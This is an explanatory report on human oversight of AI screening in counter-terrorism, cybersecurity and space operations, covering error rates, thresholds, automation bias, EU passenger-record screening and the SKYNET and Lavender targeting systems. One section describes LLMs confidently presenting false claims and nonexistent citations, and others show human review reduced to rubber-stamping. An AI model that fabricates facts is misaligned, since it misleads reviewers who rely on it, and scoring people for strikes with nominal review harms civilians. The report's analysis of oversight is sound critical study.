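# Human-AI teaming and oversight in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and space operations

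## How people and AI systems divide an analysis, and how errors are counted

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system each do part of one analysis, and the result depends on both. This is now common in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and space operations, where a few analysts face far more records than they could read, nearly all of them harmless. Software therefore goes through the records first, and people review what it selects. Governments and companies usually present the person at the end of the process as the safeguard, but that person sometimes approves the system's errors instead of catching them.

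A border agency's software compares airline bookings with patterns that the agency associates with terrorist travel, and flags one passenger. An officer decides whether to stop him at the gate. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, an alert shows that an employee's account logged in at three in the morning from a country where the company has no office. An analyst has to close the alert or investigate it, a decision called alert triage. These two examples describe typical situations, but the next one, from space operations, is a real event. In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) fired the thrusters of its Aeolus satellite to move it off a potential collision course with a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink constellation, according to ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019). Operators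 call a predicted close approach like this a conjunction.

In each example, a person has to act on a suspicion before anyone can know whether it is right. Sometimes nobody ever finds out. After Aeolus moved, for example, nobody could learn whether the two satellites would have hit each other.

### Who does which step

An analysis has roughly five steps: collecting material, sorting it, interpreting what remains, recommending a course of action and carrying it out. The model of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) has four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They treated which functions to automate, and how far, as a design question, and warned that automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing some of it. Splitting their "analysis" into sorting and interpreting is useful because a tool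 that ranks records makes different errors from one that writes an assessment.

A machine can do any or all of the five steps, and people do the rest. For a conjunction, radars and telescopes collect positions, software computes the orbits and the risk, and engineers interpret the result and decide on a manoeuvre. An email filter may do all five steps, quarantining a message before anyone has read it. An intelligence officer may collect a report from a human source, have a chatbot summarise it, and then write the recommendation alone.

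Since 2022, AI systems' share of analysis has gradually expanded from sorting towards interpreting and recommending because of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and write documents. Working with Australian partners, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, studied the work of intelligence analysts. Its report, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), concluded that tools already on the market could speed up searching for data, planning reports and even checking how secret a document should be. At the time, American and Australian managers were banning such tools or limiting them to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described military systems as moving from analytic tools to "increasingly directive and generative components" of the team.

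How far a person can check a machine's step depends partly on whether a person could have done it. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), an essay for intelligence analysts that has not been peer reviewed, separates AI-facilitated outputs from AI-generated ones. AI-facilitated outputs come from software that collates, formats or categorises records as an analyst could, only faster and on a larger scale, so an analyst can redo a sample and compare the results. AI-generated outputs include statistical patterns that a machine-learning model finds across millions of records and that no analyst could have found alone. Because an analyst cannot redo this work, the reviewer has to test the output against outside evidence. This takes longer, and the reviewer may not have the evidence.

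### In the loop, on the loop, and deciding from a list

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An old scale of automation by Sheridan and Verplank, which PetroWiki reproduces in a revised form, puts these arrangements at adjacent levels, where the computer performs its chosen action *if* the human approves or *unless* the human disapproves. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer overseeing passenger screening steps away, an in-the-loop system stops no one, while an on-the-loop system stops every passenger it flags.

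The usual argument for moving a person from "in the loop" to "on the loop" is speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, made this argument to a Senate committee in February 2020, in testimony that *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes at length. The usual argument against the move is that the person's supervision may be nominal. Human Rights Watch, writing about armed robots in 2012, counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision of them was so limited.

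DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop using the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". His best example is adaptive cruise control. The same driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and off, but on the loop if it includes only regulating speed and distance. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, so even a glance qualifies. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, similarly warns that the label "human in-the-loop" suggests that the degree of human control is clear. These are good objections to using the terms as a standard for regulation, but the terms still work as descriptions if the writer specifies which step the loop covers.

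Most of the tools that analysts use are decision support systems, which sort, score or recommend while a person formally decides. That decision can be real and still depend wholly on what the software selected. The US Space Force squadron that tracks objects in orbit was generating about 600,000 conjunction messages a day in 2023, three times the rate of 2020, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* reports that a typical satellite in low orbit gets hundreds of alerts a week, of which about two per ESA satellite need hours of an analyst's work. A human operator at ESA still decides whether to manoeuvre, according to *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit*. But if the screening wrongly discarded a third dangerous approach, the analyst would never learn of it and so could not decide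 whether to accept the risk.

Even for the items on the list, people may have less choice than they appear to. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to rate suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone and build its safeguards accordingly.

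### Counting errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless person, event or object that it flags as a threat, and a miss, or false negative, is a real threat that it does not flag. How many of each to expect depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything examined, which people are bad at taking into account.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real threats that the system catches, and *f* for the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless items that it flags. Of everything examined, a fraction *ps* is both threatening and flagged, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* is harmless and flagged. So:

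precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Bayes' theorem shows that even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare. In a population of one million people with 10 threats, a detector with sensitivity *s* = 0.9 and false-positive rate *f* = 0.001 flags 9 of the threats and about 1,000 of the other 999,990 people. Its precision, the share of flags that are real threats, is 9 in 1,009, or below 1%. An officer working through these flags reviews roughly 111 innocent people for every real threat.

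In a laboratory test on a sample that is half threats and half harmless people, the same detector has a precision of 99.9%, with *s* and *f* unchanged. Both precision figures are correct, and they differ only because the base rates differ. A buyer who sees only the laboratory figure therefore learns almost nothing about the detector's precision at the border.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The detector in the example classifies 99.9% of the million people correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% correctly.

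*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic treatment for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that leave traces in about ten records each. The base rate is then 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When threats are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate rather than measured it, and a site under heavier attack would have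 a higher share of real alarms. But most alarms can be false even when threats are less rare. In *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both hostile and harmless traffic, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that no threat is present when no alarm sounds. Silence is almost always correct, whatever the quality of the detector, because almost no events are threats. An operator therefore learns nothing useful about the detector from its silence, since a detector that had stopped working would look nearly the same from day to day.

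*s* and *f* have to come from tests on cases where the answer is already known. In real use, people can find false alarms by investigating each flag to the end, but most misses go unnoticed unless the attack succeeds. A claim about how many threats a system catches in real use therefore needs more scrutiny than a claim about how often it raises false alarms.

Many systems attach a confidence score to each flag. Calibration is how closely those scores match how often the flags prove right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the alerts marked "80% likely to be an attack" turn out to be attacks. Calibration differs from precision. A system that marked each of the 1,009 flagged people "0.9% likely" would be well calibrated even though most of its flags were wrong, and the officer reading the score would know that any given flag was probably false. A system that gave every traveller the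 same probability, 10 in a million, could also be calibrated, but it would be useless because it would not distinguish one traveller from another. The EDPS wants decision support systems to show confidence scores so that operators can judge how far to rely on an output. This works only if someone has checked the calibration at the base rate where the system is used.

### Thresholds and what an error costs

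A system usually computes a score and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but flags more harmless people, and raising it does the opposite. Axelsson illustrates this trade-off with a detector that flags everything, and so misses nothing, and one that flags nothing, and so never raises a false alarm. Better technology lets a detector catch more threats for the same number of false alarms, but the trade-off remains for any imperfect detector.

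Here are invented but plausible figures for the same million travellers at a stricter and a looser setting than the original.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Loose | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Which row is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the table does not show. Moving from the strict to the middle setting prevents four misses but adds 900 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 225 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from middle to loose prevents one more miss but adds another 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 9,000 times as bad. The strict setting is better than having no detector only if a miss is at least 20 times as bad.

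The same software with the same error rates can be reasonable in one use and indefensible in another. A ratio in the thousands is easy to defend if a false alarm means ten minutes of questions at an airport and a miss means a bomb on an aircraft. If a false alarm means that soldiers kill the wrong person, it is hard to see how the ratio could reach 20, and on these figures nobody should act on the flags at all. The two errors can also affect different people. Travellers bear the burden of false alarms at an airport, while the agency that sets the threshold will hear about a missed bomb.

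In cybersecurity, false alarms mostly take up labour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma between acting on every signal, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. The paper analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise. Satellite operators can also wait, since the computed risk of most conjunctions falls during the week before closest approach as more tracking data comes in. A border officer can't wait in this way when a passenger's flight is boarding.

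Human review is the main reason organisations feel able to run loose thresholds. If a person looks at each flag before anything happens, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time instead of leading to a detention or a strike. Suppose a reviewer of the 1,009 flagged travellers correctly clears nine in ten of the harmless ones and correctly keeps nine in ten of the threats. About 100 harmless people and 8 threats remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 7.5%, but one more threat is missed. The review is worth having, even though most of the people still on the list are harmless and, at ten minutes a case, it takes one person more than four working weeks.

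All of that gain depends on the reviewer knowing or noticing something that the software did not. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same booking data will tend to be wrong in the same cases as the software. If the reviewer approves everything, precision does not change, and the threshold is too loose because whoever chose it expected the reviewer to reject some false alarms.

### Automation bias

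Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, the psychologist Skitka distinguished the two kinds of error it produces. People commit an error of commission when they follow a machine's directive without verifying it, or even against other evidence in front of them. For example, an officer might detain a traveller on the screen's instruction, though the passport and interview show a mistaken identity. People commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when an officer waves through a nervous man with a forged visa because the screen shows no alert.

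Errors of commission and omission can both occur with simple software that does not use AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, where those responsible trusted faulty accounting software over the sub-postmasters, 736 of whom were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. In Skitka's experiment on omissions, volunteers missed far more of the unannounced events with a monitoring aid than without one.

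Definitions of "automation bias" vary somewhat. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use the term only for errors caused by wrong advice and treat errors from missing advice as complacency. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for judging oversight. A rule that a person must confirm every flag guards against following wrong advice, but it doesn't help catch threats the machine missed, and may make them harder to catch if confirming flags takes up the person's time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency where other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It occurred in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

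Reviewers can also trust the machine too little. Axelsson believed that a security officer whose alarms are mostly false would soon learn to ignore them all. He did not test this with an experiment, but it is plausible because someone who dismissed all 1,009 flags in the example without reading them would be right 99% of the time. Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which distrust of the automation caused the harm. Depending on their experience with the machine, reviewers may come to approve everything or dismiss everything. In both cases they have stopped checking, and a legal duty to keep a person involved does not by itself prevent this.

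### When the machine writes prose

The vocabulary so far fits a classifier, a program that puts items into categories. Given enough cases with known answers, anyone can count its errors and work out *s* and *f*, and if there are too many false alarms, someone can move the threshold. The same applies to an LLM that sorts alerts into "harmless" and "suspicious". If an LLM writes an assessment, its errors can be counted this way only with much more work, if at all, because one page may contain thirty claims of which twenty-eight are right.

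The other two are usually called hallucinations, meaning false statements that an LLM presents as fact. Ellison dislikes the term and groups it with others that make software sound autonomous or even sentient. He says it covers both outputs that stem from errors and biases in the underlying data and outputs that the tool fabricates when its information is incomplete. He has a point, because these two problems call for different remedies.

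An LLM's false sentences are hard for a reviewer to spot because they read like its true ones. A human author who is guessing often writes vaguely or leaves out the date, but an LLM can confidently report an event that never happened, with a name and a date. The reviewer also has no dependable confidence score. The model computes probabilities for its next words, but a probable wording can still make a false claim. If the user asks how sure it is, the answer is more generated text, and "90% confident" means something only if somebody has tested such answers on the same kind of question.

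References help a reviewer less than they seem to. A cited document may not exist, or it may not support the sentence that cites it, which is harder to catch because the link works. SCSP's report describes a partial remedy in which software retrieves relevant documents and the model answers from them. This makes wrong inferences less likely but doesn't rule them out. The reviewer still has to open each document, find the passage and compare it with the claim, and for thirty claims that can take longer than writing the page would have.

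## Screening air passengers for terrorism in the European Union

Under a directive of April 2016, every member state of the European Union (EU) except Denmark has to screen airline bookings for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Airlines keep a file on each booking, the passenger name record (PNR), and send it to a national office, the passenger information unit. The unit uses software to compare the record with watch lists and descriptions of suspicious travel. If the software finds a match, an officer must review it before the unit alerts the police, so the system has a human in the loop. The European Commission, which proposed the directive, has published the share of passengers that the software flagged and the share that remained after review. These two figures can be used to estimate how much the review achieves.

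### What a booking record contains

Airlines create these records to sell and manage seats. A record may hold travel dates, itinerary, contact details, travel agent, payment method, seat and baggage, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of how member states applied the directive. It can also include "general remarks" by airline staff, which Thönnes (2021), a public-law researcher, contrasted with clearly defined items such as the date of birth.

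Most of this information comes from the passenger, and nobody verifies it. Airlines must pass on what they have already collected for their own business, but they need not collect more or ensure that the record is complete. Some records contain little more than a name, a date and a route. National authorities told the Commission that poor and incomplete data were the main obstacle to using the records fully. Airlines answered that "quality" was the wrong standard for information that passengers merely declare. The faults are often trivial, such as a misspelt name, "Mr" attached to a surname, or an email address in the payment field, but they can make a record unreadable to the software even when a person would understand it.

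A missing date of birth is a more serious problem, because a unit may be unable to tell two people with a common name apart without it. The date usually comes from advance passenger information, the identity data in the machine-readable strip of a passport. In 2020, EU law required airlines to collect this information only on flights arriving from outside the EU, and it was generally missing on flights within the EU. All but one of the participating states had nevertheless given notice that they would also collect booking records on flights within the EU.

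Travel agencies and tour operators handle up to half of all flight reservations in some member states, but they usually give the airline only the passenger's name and whether the passenger is a child. They withhold contact and payment details because they fear that the airline will approach their customers directly. Investigators want these details because a shared credit card or email address can link passengers who otherwise seem unconnected.

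### One record through the passenger information unit

When a man books a flight to Paris from outside the EU, the airline sends his booking record to the French unit between 48 and 24 hours before departure. Passport data arrive only at check-in, so the booking record gives the police more time to prepare. The directive forbids the unit to process data that reveal his religion, ethnic origin, health or other sensitive characteristics, so the unit's computers filter them out.

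The software then compares his record with databases, including national watch lists, Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents and, in most countries, the Schengen Information System (SIS). European police and border forces use SIS to post alerts on wanted or missing people and objects. The software can look for an exact match if the record includes a date of birth, but if it has only a common name to go on, it may match him to someone else.

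It also compares the record with "pre-determined criteria", which describe a way of travelling instead of a named person. Thönnes noted that the Commission meant these criteria to find "unknown" suspects and that the directive barely defines the criteria. One example in the Commission's review is a passenger who takes a route common among drug traffickers, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash. Other examples are a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. Staff derive the criteria from past investigations and intelligence, and some units test new criteria on old records before using them. In 2020 some countries had only begun to use criteria, which take more analytical work than a list.

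If either comparison produces a hit, an officer reviews it. For a watch-list hit, the officer checks whether the passenger is the person on the list, and a date of birth or passport number is often enough to settle this. A hit on the criteria means only that the passenger travels as some past offenders did. The booking can't show whether the passenger is also an offender, so the officer needs other information. In one case that a government gave the Commission, the criteria suggested that a passenger might be on the way to a terrorist training camp. Analysts found many earlier trips to the same place in the passenger's travel history, with attempts to conceal the final destination. The authorities later confirmed the passenger's involvement in a violent extremist organisation.

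When the officer confirms a hit, the unit sends it to the police, customs or, in many countries, an intelligence service. That authority decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. The directive forbids it from relying on automated processing alone for any decision that significantly affects the passenger.

### What the counts show

The European Commission gave the following shares of all passengers whose records the units had collected. The last column follows from the other two.

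| Year | Flagged by the software | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |

In 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 of every million passengers. Officers discarded about 4,800 of these flags and forwarded the other 1,100. In 2018, they discarded a slightly larger share, about five in six.

The low percentages do not show that the systems "deliver targeted results", as the Commission concluded from the fact that nearly all travellers are left alone. Selecting 0.11% of passengers at random would leave just as many alone. Judging the targeting requires knowing the list's precision, the share of passengers on it who were flagged correctly, and the Commission's figures do not cover what happened after the handover to the police.

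The figures do put an upper limit of 19% on the software's precision in 2019, which assumes that all 1,100 people passed on were real offenders and that officers wrongly discarded nobody. The limit for terrorism alone must be lower, because the counts also cover drug trafficking, fraud and other serious crimes. If 10 in every million travellers were terrorists, as assumed in the previous section, precision would be at most 0.17% for the software and 0.9% after review, even if neither the software nor the officers missed any of them.

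The false alarm rate changes little between these two cases, from 0.48% if all 1,100 were offenders to 0.59% if only 10 were. The published counts therefore show fairly well how often the software flags harmless people, but they barely narrow down its precision, the share of flagged people who are offenders.

A discarded flag is not always a false alarm. One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them without more identifying data would be too cumbersome and ultimately impossible. Some of those passengers may have been the people on the list. Other matches are correct, but the unit is supposed to ignore them because the person is wanted for an offence that the directive does not cover. The counts also combine hits from watch lists and criteria, although the two go wrong for different reasons. The Commission conceded that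 the national statistics were not standardised and did not lend themselves to "hard quantitative analysis".

### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in June 2022 (*Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)*, 2022). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has published the ruling and its main passages in English as *CJEU Case C-817/19*. The judges found that the directive sought to introduce "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance that seriously interfered with privacy. They upheld it only by interpreting it far more narrowly than many governments had.

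The court held that how intrusive automated analysis is depends essentially on the criteria and databases it uses. Staff must therefore fix the criteria in advance, and a unit may not use a self-learning system that changes the criteria or their weights without human intervention. News reports described the ruling less precisely. EU Reporter, for example, wrote that self-learning systems could not be used in "collecting" passenger data, but the ban concerns how the units assess it. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who opposed the scheme, described a ban on "black box" algorithms that assign a risk value.

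Breyer's version goes further than a ban on systems that change themselves. A model trained on old records and frozen before use would never alter its own criteria, so it might satisfy a literal reading of the ban. It would still have to meet another of the Court's requirements, that the authorities be able to explain a hit. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the Court's requirement that a passenger be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. He cannot do that if nobody can explain why the model flagged him.

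The Court also wanted individual review to follow clear and uniform rules, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which officer is on duty. Criteria must take account of circumstances in the passenger's favour as well as those against him. Units must review the criteria regularly, and data protection supervisors must have access to them. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) treated these requirements as standards for future security laws, not just for air travel.

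The ruling also limits what the units may examine and for how long. Under "general remarks", they may receive only listed details about children, such as the name and contact details of a guardian. Officers reviewing a hit must check that the suspected crime is terrorism or a serious crime with an objective link to air travel. A government may screen flights within the EU only on routes or at airports where it has specific grounds, unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. A unit may not keep the records of passengers against whom it has found nothing for more than six months. Someone outside the unit must approve any disclosure of older records.

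### Whether review repairs low precision

In 2019, officers' review of the software's hits cut the list from 5,900 names per million passengers to 1,100, which clearly helped the 4,800 people removed. The cut raised the list's precision by a factor of 5.4 at most, and by that much only if the officers discarded no real threat. If 1% of the software's hits were right, at most about 5% of the names the police received were right.

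Officers can come close to that limit with watch-list hits, because they can clear a namesake with some confidence by checking a date of birth or passport number that the software did not use. Review of criteria hits is weaker, because rereading the booking only confirms the details that triggered the hit, such as a cash payment or an unusual route. Being able to explain a hit doesn't solve this, since the explanation can be accurate and the passenger harmless, but it lets a supervisor see how weak a rule is and lets a passenger dispute it. The duty to consider circumstances in the passenger's favour should improve precision more, if the unit has any information about them.

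Reviewing hits also takes time. At ten minutes each, 5,900 hits would take one officer almost six months. According to the European Commission, national units have handled this workload in different ways. Some don't compare bookings with the SIS at all. Others search only the alerts most relevant to terrorism and serious crime, which saves work but may miss people. Others search every category of alert and have officers remove the irrelevant matches.

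If every record included a date of birth, many of the matches that officers now clear by hand would not occur. Some airlines already ask for extra details and charge passengers who enter them wrongly, and national authorities report that these airlines' data are much more reliable. However, collecting more details would give governments more information about every traveller.

Review may even make matters worse for the 1,100 who remain, because a police officer at the gate may take a hit more seriously if he hears that a specialist unit has confirmed it, although "confirmed" can mean only that the booking fits a rule. It is not known whether this happens, and the units are poorly placed to notice, because in some countries the police tell them little about what happened to the people they passed on. The authorities there cite confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations.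 In one member state, they believed that national law gave them no basis for reporting back on individuals. Without learning the outcomes, officers in the units can't tell whether they pass on too many hits or too few.

The value of the Court's mandatory review therefore depends on the kind of hit. The review is a real check on mistaken identity where the identifying data exist. When a passenger is flagged by screening criteria, it protects them from an automatic decision but leaves much of the uncertainty unresolved for the police and for the passenger they stop.

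### Rare finds and proportionality

Governments say that the system finds people the police would otherwise have missed, and that a few such finds justify many brief checks. They don't base their defence on its precision. The Commission's review describes a suspect in a kidnapping and attempted murder whom police arrested as he landed from Asia. Investigators found his car at the airport and used its navigation system to locate the victim's body. In another case, a rule that a unit had written after earlier arrests flagged a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

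These finds are serious, but governments chose the examples, and a list of successes without the failures can't show how often the system works. Only three of the thirteen case studies in the review concern terrorism. One is the suspected traveller to a training camp. In another, a unit traced the past movements of a man whom police had already arrested over suspected activities for Islamic State in Syria, so the software had not discovered him. The third involved a man with links to a terrorist organisation. Police stopped him on arrival in a country that had banned him and sent him back the same day. Statewatch (2020), a civil liberties organisation, called the Commission's evidence of necessity "rather paltry". The Commission had already pointed out that booking data are usually one piece of evidence among several, so nobody can isolate what they contributed.

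Critics object mainly to the storage of passengers' data before any hit. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, reminded the Commission in a letter that those authorities had already criticised the indiscriminate, long-term retention of data on passengers whom border controls had cleared. The Commission answered that a false alarm intrudes on a person more than storage does, because staff never look at most stored records. It also argued that units need years of records to learn what normal travel looks like and so avoid flagging innocent people. For the critics, keeping data on everyone is itself the harm, so more precise software would not resolve their objection.

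The judgment did not settle this dispute. Digital rights campaigners at EDRi objected that the Court lets units keep records for longer if screening has linked the passenger to terrorism or serious crime. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that "targeted" retention means little when a unit finds its targets by mining every passenger's data. De Capitani (2023), in *Passenger name record (PNR) data*, argued that the ruling should have led to a review of the national laws implementing the directive. The counts from 2018 and 2019 predate the ruling, so they can't show whether its conditions made the hits more accurate.

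### The misses

The directive requires governments to count at least the passengers whose data they collect and exchange and those they identify for further examination. Neither count shows how many offenders flew without a hit. Some probably did, because a misspelt name can prevent a watch-list match, and an agency booking may lack the payment details that a criterion needs. A unit that searches only some SIS alerts won't find people listed under the others, and an officer who cannot confirm an identity may discard a correct match.

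Offenders can also adapt to screening. Police already know of "broken travel", in which someone flies part of the way and continues by train or ferry to hide the final destination. Law enforcement experts warned the Commission that screening flights could push more offenders towards other transport. If it did, offenders would make up a smaller share of air passengers, and the same software would produce fewer true hits. The statistics would look the same if the software had become worse at catching people.

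A unit could estimate its misses by checking how many people later convicted of terrorism had flown without being flagged, but it would need their old booking records. Under the 2022 judgment, units must delete a passenger's records after six months unless they have found something that points to a risk, so they have to delete the records of the offenders they missed.

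## Scoring people as suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, and Lavender, an Israeli military system, scored people by how closely they resembled those whom intelligence officers already believed to be couriers or militants. Both systems derived the pattern from these examples, whereas staff at Europe's passenger information units write their own screening criteria, so an officer there can at least read the rule behind a hit. SKYNET searched phone records in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza, and officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike on the man's home.

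### SKYNET's seven couriers

The NSA's own error figures appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors" (phone identities) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each one, the software computed 80 features of travel, calls and daily routine. The Intercept (2015) also described another presentation, which listed behaviour the NSA found suspicious, such as frequently changing SIM cards, only receiving calls, visiting airports and making overnight trips.

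The analysts had the phone identities of seven known couriers. They left one out, trained the software to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, and tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each courier. They assumed all 100,000 random phones were harmless.

The analysts' first method compared each phone with the average courier. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of the other phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18%. To find more training examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these examples, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

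The last two columns here apply those rates to the test sample and to all the phones.

| Method | False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | False alarms per 100,000 phones | False alarms among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

If every phone had a different owner, even the best version would flag about 4,400 harmless people. The real number is uncertain because one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share a phone. Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. With 100 courier phones in the country, the best version would flag 4,450 phones, 50 of them used by couriers, for a precision of about 1%. With 1,000 courier phones, precision would be about 10%.

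Even these rates are based on very few cases. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 0.008% means eight phones in the test sample. The extra examples also worsened another of the NSA's measures, mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better. By keeping only numbers with "interesting" travel, the analysts had also trained the software to score phones higher for movements that they already found suspicious.

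### The journalist near the top of the list

When the analysts ran SKYNET on all 55 million phones, the highest-scoring one that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Their slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His job could explain the score, since he had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and reported on the Taliban for years. Files from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda members saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with.

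Zaidan was probably a suspect before SKYNET flagged him. The slide includes his number in a US database of over a million people with suspected links to terrorism, which suggests that the government already had a file on him. The slides contain no evidence for the accusation, yet the analysts used him as an example of what SKYNET could do. If Zaidan was telling the truth, SKYNET flagged him wrongly, and the result looked like a success because an earlier list contained the same mistake.

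The analysts also found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and concluded that they were "on the right track". The scores were evidently somewhat informative, but a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The count also provides no information about the other 479 phones.

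The slides do not show whether SKYNET scores led to strikes, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents showed that the US chose drone targets partly by analysing metadata. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that makes the claim in that title. That is possible, but only if the scores led to strikes. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a judge dismissed the case of Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker whose lawyer said the US had been trying to kill him, after the government claimed that the case would expose state secrets.

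### How Israeli officers described Lavender

Officers have described how the military used Lavender's scores, but the military has not published any test results for the system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm linked to AI, has a copy of most of the text.

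According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The exact inputs are not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

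Human Rights Watch (2024) identified positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's probable method, based on a presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". In this method, the software receives data on some people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group, and looks for features that set the first group apart. Its output measures how closely a person resembles the labelled militants, and is then converted to a scale of 1 to 100. A rating of 80 therefore cannot be read as an 80% chance that the person is a militant unless someone has checked that the ratings are calibrated.

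Officers chose a threshold and treated people who scored above it as potential targets. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6% of the population, most of them as junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly. The military then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

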